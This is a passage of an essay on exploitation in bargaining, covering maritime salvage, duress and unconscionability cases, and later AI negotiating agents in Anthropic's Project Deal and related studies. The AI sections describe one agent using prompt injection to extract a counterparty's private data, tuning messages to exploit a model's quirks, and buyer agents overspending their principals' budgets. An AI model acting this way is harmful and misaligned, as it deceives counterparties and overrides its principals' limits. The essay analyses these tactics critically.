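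The consideration rule is a clumsy way to reach this result. Applied strictly, it would also cancel a raise that an employer gave gladly, and the fishermen might have got around it by promising a little extra work. Courts now ask more directly whether one side forced the change on the other, which lawyers call *economic duress*. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Cooper, 1996), a lecture by an Australian judge, describes a shipbuilder that demanded ten percent more on the remaining instalments for a tanker after the dollar fell by ten percent. The buyers paid because they were negotiating a lucrative contract to hire out the tanker. An English judge held that the builder's threat to break the contract was duress, but the buyers still lost because they waited until eight months after delivery to ask for their money back.

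A threat to do something lawful can also be wrong. Lennox-King's study of duress in maritime law, *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard*, gives blackmail as the example. If the agent selling the van learns that the buyer has been working while claiming sick pay, he is free to report it, but he can't offer to keep quiet for an extra $400.

English courts go only a little further than this. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the majority found only two kinds of case in which courts had set aside agreements because of lawful pressure. In the first, somebody uses knowledge of a crime by the other party, or by that party's close relative, to get a personal benefit. In the second, somebody who already faces a legal claim uses improper means to maneuver the claimant into dropping it. In one case of the second kind, shipowners broke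 a contract by hiring out the promised ship to someone else. They assured the customers they would provide another ship and pay for any losses, so the customers didn't look for one elsewhere. Once it was too late to look, the owners offered the substitute only if the customers gave up their claims.

The airline won. It had cut the supply of tickets to a small travel agency that depended on them, as its contract allowed, and offered a new contract only if the agency dropped its claims for unpaid commission. The majority stressed that English law has no general doctrine of good faith in making contracts or of unequal bargaining power.

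The shipowners' case suggests that, in the van sale, it matters whether the agent created the buyer's need. If he tells the buyer on Thursday, "Don't bother looking at others, it's yours on Saturday for $7,000," and then asks for $7,400 late on Saturday, he is using a need he created to charge the buyer more. That seems wrong even if nothing they said on Thursday was legally binding.

### Rescue at sea

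More often, the need exists before the agent arrives. In *Post v. Jones*, a U.S. Supreme Court case, the whaling ship *Richmond* had run onto rocks near the Bering Strait in August 1849 with a nearly full cargo. The nearest port of safety was 5,000 miles away, and winter was two or three weeks off. Three other whalers arrived, and the *Richmond*'s captain asked one of them to take his crew and told its captain to help himself to the oil. Another captain offered to take some of the men and some of the oil, provided that there was an auction. The next day, some of the oil sold for $1 a barrel and some for 75 cents, and the ship sold for $5, though no money changed hands.

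The Court held that the sale was void because there had been no market, no competition, and "one party had absolute power and the other no choice but submission". It treated the buyers as *salvors*, people who save property at sea and can claim a reward from its owners. It awarded them half of what they had saved, plus payment for carrying the owners' half from Hawaii to New York. The Court meant this to be generous. The salvors had moved the oil in a couple of days at little risk, but they had given up a chance to fill their ships with their own catch.

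In 1875 the steamship *Medina* sank in the Red Sea and left 550 pilgrims on a rock six feet above the water. According to Cooper, the captain of a passing ship refused £2,000 to take them to Jeddah, refused to let an arbitrator set the price, and held out for £4,000, the whole fare for their original voyage from Sumatra. The *Medina*'s captain agreed, and the English courts later set the agreement aside. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), the master of a tug demanded £1,000 before he would pass a rope to a ship in danger of colliding with another. The court reduced the payment to £200.

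In each case a captain made the deal with the owners' money. The first judge in the *Medina* case gave protecting absent owners as one reason for controlling such agreements. A captain stranded on a rock with 550 people will agree to almost anything, and he should, but the owners have to pay for what he agrees to.

The courts accepted some high prices for salvage. Lennox-King quotes an 1891 judgment that salvors and the people they help are generally on unequal terms, but that this invalidates an agreement only if the sum is also exorbitant. A salvor may even refuse to act except on its own terms. Courts want ships to stop for each other, and cancelling every hard bargain might discourage them from stopping.

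A salvor can claim a reward without any agreement, so a court that cancels an agreed price already has a practice for deciding what the salvor should be paid instead. Ordinary sales lack this fallback. A judge who cancelled the sale of the van would usually just order the van and the money returned, leaving the buyer without the vehicle he needed.

### Terms that no one would choose

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is *unconscionable*. The leading case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Mrs. Williams had bought household goods from the store on installments since 1957. An obscure clause spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. In April 1962, when she owed $164, she bought a stereo for $514.95. She soon missed a payment, and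 the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. She had paid about $1,400 by then, and if those payments had gone to her oldest debts first, she would already have owned most of the goods.

The store had written on the back of the stereo contract that she received $218 a month from the government, on which she supported herself and seven children. A lower court condemned the sale but thought it had no power to intervene. The D.C. Circuit held that it did, and said unconscionability generally requires that one party lacked a meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favored the other. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether these contracts met that test. Fleming (2014) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Unconscionability as the 'Law of the Poor'* that the litigation helped bring about local legislation on installment sales to poor borrowers.

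Mrs. Williams's case involved both need and a clause that few customers would have understood. A plain price of $7,400 for a sound van isn't close to unconscionable, even if the buyer is poor. But the first part of the test lets a court consider the other side's alternatives, which the UK Supreme Court was reluctant to do.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of him. In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer argued that this can happen without threats or small print, in a deal that the exploited person agrees to and gains from. The rescue of the *Medina*'s passengers was worth far more than £4,000 to them.

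This account needs a measure of unfairness that doesn't depend on whether the victim gained. Wertheimer's measure is roughly the price that informed buyers and sellers would reach in a competitive market, where neither could profit from the other's special predicament. Suppose a dealer across town sells vans like the seller's for $7,100 but is closed until Tuesday, and the buyer will lose a delivery job if he has no van tomorrow morning. The job makes a van tomorrow worth another $2,000 to him, so his limit rises from $8,000 to $10,000. The surplus doubles to $4,000, and the even split under the Nash rule moves from $7,000 to $8,000. The seller earns $1,000 more because the buyer is desperate, but the fair price by Wertheimer's measure is still about $7,100.

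At $8,000 the buyer gains $2,000 compared with no deal, twice what he would have gained from an even split without the emergency. He also pays $900 more than the competitive price. The $900 is a better guide to whether the seller has taken advantage of him, since the $2,000 gain is large only because his alternative is so bad.

Wertheimer's test works better for a buyer in unusual trouble in an ordinary market, like this one, than for a whole town in trouble at once. After a disaster, the competitive price of a generator may be very high because many people want one and few are for sale. Where everyone in a market is poor, competitive prices or wages can still seem to take advantage of them.

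### The nonworseness argument

The whalers in *Post v. Jones* argued that their sale was valid because it was better for everyone than losing the cargo. The Court answered that the argument "would justify every sale to a salvor". Wertheimer examined a philosophical version of it, which he called the *nonworseness claim*. It holds that if an agent may refuse to deal with someone at all, making a deal can't be morally worse than refusing, provided that the deal leaves that person better off than no deal, he freely consents to it, and it harms nobody else. The claim implies that if the seller may keep her van, she may also sell it for $9,900.

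Unlike the simpler rule about being better off than with no deal, this claim doesn't excuse the invented rival offer, if deception undermines consent. It doesn't excuse the fishermen either, because they had no right to refuse to work.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski used the nonworseness claim in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) to defend sellers who sharply raise the price of necessities after a disaster. Most people who own a generator do nothing for the victims of a distant hurricane, and nobody blames them. Someone who drives a generator there and sells it for a high price has at least helped somebody, so it seems odd to condemn him and excuse people who stayed home. Zwolinski also argued that high prices bring in more supplies and discourage people from buying more than they need. He later added that the nonworseness claim shows only that gouging is permissible, not that gougers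 are virtuous.

One reply is that refusing isn't always permissible. A captain who sailed past 550 people on a rock would have done something terrible, so the claim can't justify his price. This reply covers life-threatening emergencies, but it doesn't cover the sale of a van, because a seller has no duty to provide strangers with vans.

In *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009), Jeremy Snyder objected that very high prices keep poorer people from getting essential goods, and that a seller who charges them fails to respect his customers as persons. Zwolinski answered that critics should compare gouging with the realistic alternatives. If generators stay at the old price, the first people in line get them and fewer generators arrive the next day. That is a serious argument about a town after a hurricane, but it does little to justify a higher price for the van. The seller has one van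 and one customer, so charging more would neither bring in more vans nor save hers for someone who needs it more.

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) challenges the claim with a case in which two children are about to be crushed in a collapsing building, and a bystander can save them only by losing both his arms. It is permissible for him to stay outside. But if he goes in and would lose his arms whether he saved one child or both, it would be wrong to save only one. Yet saving one is better for the children than staying outside. So an act can be wrong even though it does more good than something the agent was free to do.

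The van differs because a fair price does cost the seller the extra money she could have charged. Still, she would accept $6,000, so selling at the dealer's price of $7,100 leaves her $1,100 better off than keeping the van. She was free to keep it because it was hers and she might have had her own uses for it, but that doesn't justify charging this buyer $9,900 once she wants to sell. She could reply that she would rather keep the van than take $7,100. That would be a fair reason for a high price if it were true, but it is false because her limit is $6,000.

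I-need-it-tomorrow prices may therefore wrong a buyer who gains from them.

 

Wertheimer separated that question from whether anyone should stop such deals. If a ban on high prices made sellers unwilling to open at nine in the evening, the buyer could be left with no van at all.

### A van by tomorrow morning

If the agent was asking every buyer for $7,400, he can ask this one for the same price. The buyer's hurry makes the price harder to refuse, but the agent isn't charging for the hurry. He can also add the cost of any extra trouble, such as delivering the van at midnight. It's doubtful that he can raise the price from $7,400 to $9,500 when he hears about the job. The van and the seller's costs haven't changed, so the extra $2,100 is a charge for the buyer's predicament.

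If raising the price to $9,500 wrongs the buyer, the agent's loyalty to the seller doesn't require it. If it is only ungenerous, the seller should decide whether to be generous. Since people disagree about which it is, it is sensible for the agent to call her and say, "He'll lose his job without it. Do you want me to ask for more?" Many sellers would be pleased to hear that their agent got $9,500 but embarrassed to say yes to that question.

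### Deadlines

The buyer would want to know about a real deadline. If the van goes to auction on Thursday, the agent helps him by saying so, even though it hurries him.

A seller can also set a deadline: "The price is $7,400 until six o'clock, and after that I'm keeping it." If she means it, she is announcing in advance that she will refuse to sell later, which is usually unobjectionable. It is more troubling if she picks six o'clock because the mechanic can't come until seven. The buyer could offer to sign at six on condition that the van passes an inspection, and a seller who turns that down is using the deadline to stop him from learning the van's condition.

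An invented auction is a false statement of fact, like the invented rival. Saying "only until six" when the seller would happily take $7,400 at seven is closer to a bluff about her limit, and a lawyer could probably say it for her under Rule 4.1. But a desperate buyer risks more by calling the bluff. At $7,400, the ordinary buyer risks losing a gain of $600, while the buyer with the job at stake risks losing $2,600. The man who most needs the van is therefore the least able to test the deadline, so the excuse that negotiators know how to discount such statements is weakest for him.

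### Pressure from software

An AI agent could message thousands of buyers all evening, whereas a human agent gets tired and only meets a desperate buyer now and then. There is some evidence that software could tell which buyers are desperate. In 2016 Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, told National Public Radio that riders were more likely to accept a surge fare when their phone batteries were nearly empty. He said that Uber didn't use this to set prices.

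In the grocery experiments described earlier, a seller trained for profit charged much more when it knew the buyer's limit. This is indirect evidence that an AI agent would use such knowledge. But those buyers had no emergencies, and a model may respond differently when a limit is high because of need. The rest of this section relies on argument rather than evidence.

Scale changes which tactics are profitable. Suppose a dealer's program handles 1,000 van buyers, of whom 100 are desperate. The vans cost the dealer $6,000 each and normally sell for $7,100. The program flags 90 of the desperate buyers and, by mistake, 90 of the others, and asks all of them for $8,000. If it refuses to lower the price, the 90 desperate buyers pay $81,000 extra in total, but the other 90 go elsewhere and the dealer loses $99,000 in profit. If it drops to $7,100 whenever a buyer objects, and only a fifth of the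 wrongly flagged buyers leave before it does, the dealer loses $19,800 and comes out $61,200 ahead, provided that the desperate buyers don't object. A human salesman could do this too, but he would have to guess well and keep his nerve 180 times, whereas the program can guess badly because it loses nothing itself by backing down.

Persistence is harder to classify. One message asking the buyer to reconsider is harmless. Forty messages, some sent at two in the morning, may contain no threats or false statements, and the buyer is free to refuse each one, but having to refuse so many times wears him down. A human agent rarely goes that far because he would have to stay up as well. An agent that keeps asking after a clear refusal gives the buyer no reason to pay more except to make the messages stop.

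The buyer may have an AI agent of his own, which would remove much of this pressure because it can ask forty other sellers tonight whether they have a van. But if he tells it "I must have a van by eight or I lose my job", it may accept any price under its cap, or tell the seller why he is in a hurry, just as some buyers' agents in the study by Zhu and colleagues revealed their budgets. He would do better to tell it the most he will pay and when he needs the van, without mentioning his job.

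Software may also make this kind of advantage-taking easier to prove. Walker-Thomas had written Mrs. Williams's income on the back of her contract, so the store couldn't deny knowing it. A dealer whose program keeps its messages would have a similar record. If the price was $7,400 at 8:40, the buyer mentioned his job at 8:41, and the price was $9,500 at 8:42, the messages would be strong evidence that the price went up because of what he said.

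## When one side has the stronger agent

A dealer's program that raises its price because a buyer has mentioned his job is taking advantage of his predicament. The same program might gain as much from a buyer who is in no trouble, just by bargaining better than his agent. People have always hired negotiators of unequal ability, and losing to a better one is normally part of fair competition. Whether that holds for AI agents depends on how the stronger one wins.

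### What a better model is worth

Anthropic measured the difference with real goods in Project Deal. In December 2025, it had Claude interview 69 employees, each for less than ten minutes, about what they would buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. It then ran four parallel markets on the workplace messaging platform Slack. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Nobody knew that the models differed. The employees exchanged goods only on the terms of one all-Opus market, so nobody lost money by being assigned Haiku.

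The same employee closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the average price was only about $20. Some gaps were much wider. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it for $35. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike in one market and $38 in another.

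The two price effects nearly cancel when both sides have Opus. On these estimates, two Opus agents would settle only 23 cents above the price two Haiku agents would reach. An employee who upgrades therefore gains money at the expense of those who haven't, but once everyone has upgraded, prices are almost back where they started and everyone has the added cost of the better model. Heath's runners were in a similar position when they all trained equally hard, though their race also benefited spectators. The extra deals are a better argument for upgrading, because a sale that wouldn't otherwise have happened usually benefits both sides. But some of them may be sales that Haiku's users would otherwise have made.

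Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice what the estimates above predict, so it probably reflects different goods as well as different agents. Those estimates may also be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

Zhu and colleagues found gaps between older models too. They tested nine, from GPT-3.5 to o3, and each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. They used 50 products and gave the buyer one of five budgets for each. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer knew only the list price and its own budget. OpenAI's o3 was the best at holding its price as a seller and at winning discounts as a buyer. As sellers, most models made about 9.6 times as much total profit as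 GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much. GPT-4o-mini earned the most per sale but closed too few sales to have the highest total profit.

To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and looked at the 39 negotiations that all seven pairings in the table completed. The third column below comes from the average payments they report. The last two columns show the same percentage changes applied to the sound van, assuming two strong agents would have settled at $7,400.

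| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Change in average price | Price of the van | Van seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | none | $7,400 | $1,400 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | +2.1% | $7,550 | $1,550 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | +2.2% | $7,560 | $1,560 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | +1.1% | $7,480 | $1,480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | −14.1% | $6,350 | $350 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | −7.6% | $6,840 | $840 |
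| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | −6.9% | $6,890 | $890 |

Zhu and colleagues write that a seller using GPT-3.5 earns 14.13% less, but that figure is the fall in the price. The seller's costs stay the same, so her profit falls much further. In the van sale, it would fall by three quarters. The average payment was over $1.2 million in every pairing, so a few expensive houses must largely determine the percentages, and the results for phones could be quite different.

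In this study, the seller's choice of agent affected the discount more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 selling, the best and worst buyers' discounts were only 2.6 percentage points apart, but with GPT-3.5 buying, changing the seller's agent moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. A private seller with a cheap agent might therefore be at a greater disadvantage against a professional buyer than a shopper with a cheap agent is against a large merchant, which is the case people usually worry about. Project Deal found the two roles about equally sensitive to the choice of agent, so this may not be a general rule.

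All these models are now fairly old. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but each bargained only with copies of itself, so the tests didn't measure how one model does against another. The gap may still persist as newer models replace these. Zhu and colleagues also ran six sizes of Qwen2.5 against each other, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the larger ones got better deals in both roles. If consumers' agents run on phones and merchants' agents run in data centers, the consumers will probably have the smaller models.

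### Whether the losers noticed

After the markets closed, Anthropic asked the employees to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also showed the employees what their agents had bought and sold in each market and asked them to rank the four results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. Anthropic takes this to mean that people with worse agents might not realize that they are worse off.

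The fairness ratings support that reading better than the rankings do. Someone who paid $12 for a lamp can't tell from the price that a better agent would have got it for under $10. But a person ranking four bundles of goods also cares about what is in them. He might sensibly prefer the market in which Haiku overpaid by $3 for the book he wanted most, and that wouldn't mean he had failed to notice a loss. The sample is also small. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a real but moderate preference could easily have gone undetected.

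### Ruthless and friendly agents

Some employees in Project Deal asked for a tough negotiator, and one told Claude to "lowball at first". Another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Anthropic found that asking for aggression made little difference. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less.

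Those employees had chosen their own instructions, so the comparison also reflects any other differences between them. Project Swap was a better test because the company decided which instructions each agent got. According to Realtid, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to make sure everyone else also got a book they liked. NDTV Profit reports that the cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their principal wanted less so that nobody went without. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus gained about 0.12, six times as much.

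Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. Anthropic also concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. A principal would probably gain more by spending ten more minutes explaining what he wants than by choosing a tougher agent.

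If 0.02 is typical, a principal gives up very little by letting the agent consider the other side, and he can hardly call the agent disloyal for doing so. But that figure comes from colleagues swapping books, and a ruthless negotiator has more to gain in a deal over a house. Training can also change how an agent bargains more than a sentence of instructions does. The small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit became a much harsher bargainer.

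In the largest experiment, Michelle Vaccaro, now an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which AI agents carried out more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as job offers and leases. Warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones, according to MIT's account as reported by Realtid. This needn't conflict with Project Swap, where the ruthless agents had a different goal, because a negotiator can be warm in manner and still refuse to lower a price.

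How much instructions matter is still unsettled. Anthropic itself points out that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that how people prompt their agents does affect the results.

### When an agent fails its own principal

Some losses in these experiments had little to do with the other side's skill. Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents never to accept a price above the budget. Qwen2.5-7B broke this rule in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 3% or less for every model from the newer GPT and DeepSeek lines. (The 6.3% is from the study's table; its text puts GPT-3.5 above 10%.) These two models were also the most likely to sell below cost.

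Buyers' agents overspent only when the budget was below the list price. Some of these budgets were below even the seller's cost, and in those cases the agent should have walked away. The users who can least afford an overdraft are therefore the most likely to get one. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within budget, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower than with tight budgets. Other agents, mostly weak ones with small budgets, kept asking for reductions after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30-round limit ended the talks.

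Staying within a budget is evidently a different ability from bargaining well. GPT-4o-mini broke its budget least often, in 0.4% of cases, while o3, the best bargainer, did so in 2.7%. A buyer who picks an agent by the discounts it wins could get one that spends more than he has.

The buyer would have a complaint in that case, but against whoever supplied his agent. The seller's agent received only an acceptance and had no way to tell that the figure was over the buyer's budget, so it could hardly have a duty to refuse.

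### Skill

Most of what the stronger agents did in Project Deal looks like ordinary competence. Opus asked $60 for the ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The owner's agent was willing to accept that price, and nothing in the account suggests that the buyer misled anyone. The owner got $30 less than in the Opus sale mostly because her own agent opened with a low price.

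An earlier section suggested that the permission to impose a competitive loss depends on whether the counterparty can refuse, understands what he is agreeing to, and decides without being deceived. When he sends an AI agent, its understanding has to stand in for his, but the two agents don't have to be equally good. If his agent can follow the terms, compare them with the alternatives and walk away when it should, he is like a client whose lawyer is less experienced than the other side's.

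The stronger agent may know more about the market, time its concessions better and find arguments that the weaker one can't answer. Suppose the van seller's agent looks up forty recent sales and shows that vans like hers usually go for $7,300 to $7,600. The buyer's agent might never have thought to check, but it now has a true and relevant reason to pay more, which it can verify. The buyer is, if anything, better informed than before.

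The agent can also study its opponent. If the buyer's agent usually raises its offer after a third refusal, the seller's agent can refuse three times, as a person would with someone known to be impatient. Each refusal is genuine, and the buyer's agent is still free to stop.

### Messages that turn an agent against its principal

According to Realtid, one agent in Vaccaro's competition tried to get private information out of the other side's agent by *prompt injection*, which means sending text that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction to follow. This can work because a language model reads its principal's orders and the counterparty's messages as the same kind of text and sometimes confuses the two.

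The closest human equivalent is a buyer who phones the seller's agent, imitates the seller's voice and tells him to accept $6,000. If the agent accepts, he does so because he thinks the seller wants him to, not because the buyer has persuaded him that $6,000 is a good price. The buyer wrongs the seller by replacing her wishes with his own in a decision that was hers to make.

The principal may have been wrong to choose software that takes orders from strangers, but that doesn't entitle the impersonator to keep the money, any more than a weak lock entitles a burglar to what he steals. The choice may matter when the principal and the supplier argue over which of them should have prevented the loss.

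The comparison suggests a rough test of whether the message would still work on an agent that knew who sent it and was looking after its principal. The imitated voice fails this test. The forty recent sales pass, and so do plain questions, even when a careless agent answers them by revealing its budget.

Other tactics are harder to classify. Anthropic expects that optimizing messages for AI agents' attention could become a powerful tool, as businesses already optimize websites for people's attention. Suppose a dealer tries ten thousand phrasings and finds that one popular model gives up another $300 whenever a message mentions the weather. Mentioning the weather gives the buyer's agent no reason to pay more, and the dealer does it only because it gets around the agent's judgment. Although the message contains no false statement or hidden instruction, the tactic seems too similar to the imitated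 voice, and the dealer would be embarrassed to explain it to the buyer.

Flattery is similar, since a salesman's compliments have nothing to do with the van either. People tolerate them partly because a human buyer can notice the flattery and resent it. Warm agents may succeed for an innocent reason, if warmth keeps both sides talking until they find a deal. Their success would be less innocent if models simply give way to anyone who is pleasant to them. The competition's main result is consistent with both explanations.

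### Mistakes the other side can see

Sometimes the weaker agent makes a mistake that the stronger one did nothing to cause. Section 153 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Contracts lets someone cancel a contract because of his own mistake if it concerned a basic assumption, made the exchange materially worse for him, and wasn't a risk he had taken on. He must also show that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or that holding him to the deal would be unconscionable.

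An English court reached a similar result in *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939). The sellers of a large quantity of hare skins mistakenly quoted their price per skin as a price per pound, and there were about three skins to the pound. The buyers had been discussing prices per skin and must have realized the mistake, so the court refused to hold the sellers to the offer.

A mistake in this sense is a false belief about the facts, not a poor judgment. If the buyer's agent agrees to pay $7,900 for the van because it thinks it can't do any better, it has bargained badly, but the sale stands. If it means to offer $7,150 but sends an offer of $71,500, the seller's agent can't honestly accept.

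AI agents make errors that fall between these. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers paid more than the list price. If the van seller's agent asks for $7,400 and is offered $7,900 with no rival bidder, it knows that something has gone wrong, because nobody looking after the buyer would offer that. It is less clear whether a court would call this a mistake, because the buyer's agent may have read the price correctly but wrongly assumed that its job was to spend the budget.

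This case seems morally much like the misplaced decimal point. The seller's agent can reply, "We're asking $7,400. Did you mean to offer more?" That costs the seller $500, but she couldn't decently have kept the money if she had bargained herself, and having a loyal agent doesn't give her a better claim to it.

Other errors are invisible to the opposing side, partly because negotiators often bluff. A buyer's agent might say that it can't go above $7,000 and then accept $7,400 two messages later. The seller's agent will assume that the first statement was a bluff, but the limit may have been real and the buyer's agent may have exceeded its principal's budget.

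It is worse to set up the other side's agent to make a mistake than to notice one it has made. Suppose a dealer learns that a popular shopping agent reads the advertised price but never opens the page of fees. He advertises the van at $7,400 and moves an $800 "preparation charge" to that page. The buyer pays $8,200 for a van worth $8,000 to him. Every statement is true and a careful reader could have found the charge, but the dealer put it where he expected the agent to miss it. Since he caused the mistake, section 153 may help the buyer, and the dealer is in no better position than a seller who answers a question about a van's faults by mentioning its new brakes.

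When both sides use software, it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, and the firm sued. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't known that anyone would be buying under a mistake, so the firm won, with one judge dissenting.

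That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. A language model, however, may write in its private reasoning that the buyer's agent seems to have misread the price, and then accept the offer. The programmer did not foresee that error, but the seller's side has a written record of noticing it. It would be strange if the seller could rely on the programmer's ignorance when her own agent had identified the mistake.

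### Unequal access

In the remaining cases, nobody made an obvious error or misled anyone, and one side lost just because it had a worse agent. According to Realtid, Vaccaro has described two possible futures. Capable models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, or the strongest models could go mainly to those with the most money and widen the differences in bargaining power. If the second happens, one could say that the losers' lack of access is unjust even though the winners haven't wronged them.

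Most winners seem to have no duty to hold back. An employee whose Opus agent got $2.68 more for a lamp didn't know what model the buyer had, and his agent used no forbidden means. A duty to hold back would require him to know how much better his agent was and to pay for the difference himself, though he had no part in creating it. Similarly, people who object to unequal legal representation generally ask for legal aid and rarely ask good lawyers to try less hard.

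The losses could still add up. Suppose someone spends $5,000 a year through an agent on things with negotiable prices. If a weak agent overpays by 2%, as in the strong-seller pairings above, that person loses about $100 a year. If it does as badly as Haiku did when buying in Project Deal, where the gap was about 12% of the average price, the loss is about $600.

But these sums compare him with someone who has a better agent. Project Deal had no group of employees who did their own bargaining, so it doesn't show whether Haiku's users would have done better bargaining for themselves. A man who hates haggling and always pays the asking price might gain from even a mediocre agent, while still paying more than a neighbor with a good one. He should compare what he pays now with what he used to pay if his complaint is that he was made worse off, and with what the neighbor pays if his complaint is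 inequality.

Unnoticed losses also weaken a common defense of competition. Mill was willing to leave sellers free because dissatisfied buyers can go elsewhere. But a buyer who can't tell that his agent bargains badly has no reason to switch, so suppliers of bad agents may never lose customers over it. A supplier can find out much more easily, by testing its agent against common opponents much as Anthropic did. If it finds that the agent regularly loses but keeps advertising it as a skilled negotiator, it deceives its customers. Part of what looks like unequal access may therefore be a wrong committed by the supplier, not by the winner of the negotiation.

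The side with the stronger agent is also innocent only if it doesn't single out weaker opponents. Suppose a dealer's program can recognize the buyer's model from the way it writes. It opens at $7,200 with strong models and $7,800 with weak ones, because it has learned that weak ones rarely push back. The van is the same and costs the dealer the same, so the extra $600 is a charge for having a poor agent, even though the buyer's agent may refuse the offer and strong agents would have ended up paying less anyway. It resembles the higher price for the man who had to have a van by morning. The dealer didn't cause the inequality between agents, but he bases his prices on it, so he can't answer buyers' complaints by saying that someone else decides which models people can afford.

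## Mandates, liability and conduct rules for negotiating AI agents

If a human agent tells the van's buyer that the failing gearbox is fine, the buyer can sue the agent for fraud, and usually the seller too. If the agent is software, the buyer can't sue it, because it isn't a person and owns nothing. The buyer could instead turn to the seller, who is the agent's principal, or to the *deployer*, the business that runs the agent and lets the seller use it, such as a classified-ads site. The *developer*, the company that trained the agent's language model, is further removed from the sale. A large car dealer that runs its own agent is both principal and deployer.

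### The contract

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, covers contracts made by software. Every U.S. state has adopted it except New York, which has a similar statute. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters' commentary treats such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. So if the seller's program accepts $7,000 for her van without her knowledge, the sale probably binds her.

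Section 14 doesn't settle whether the program ought to have accepted. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* reports that the employees in Project Deal gave their agents a general mandate in a short interview and never approved individual deals. One agent bought its principal a duplicate of a snowboard the principal already owned. A human agent who exceeds their authority may be liable for the loss. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an agent who is authorized to spend up to $100 on a courier, spends $150, and owes the principal the extra $50. A program has no money to repay the principal, so the principal bears the loss unless the deployer has promised to cover it.

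Section 10 of the same Act protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. A buyer who types $74,000 instead of $7,400, and gets no chance to correct it, can usually escape the deal if he reports the mistake promptly and hasn't used the van. This protection doesn't apply if his own agent sends the wrong figure. The United Nations commission on trade law adopted a model law in 2024 that covers this case. Under it, the other side can't rely on a program's action if the program's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. The rule fits an agent that offers $7,900 for a van priced at $7,400, but a model law has no force until a country enacts it.

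### False statements

The best-known decision on a program's false statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, which another page of the site gave correctly, allowed no claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

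The passenger won because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada was both principal and deployer, so the case gives little guidance on dividing responsibility between the van's seller and an ads site.

When the lie is about the goods, the buyer often needn't prove that anyone knew the statement was false. Under American sales law, a seller's statement of fact about the goods becomes a warranty if it is part of the basis of the deal, even if she didn't intend a guarantee. If her program writes that the gearbox works when it doesn't, the buyer can probably claim $1,500, the difference in value between the van as described and the van he got.

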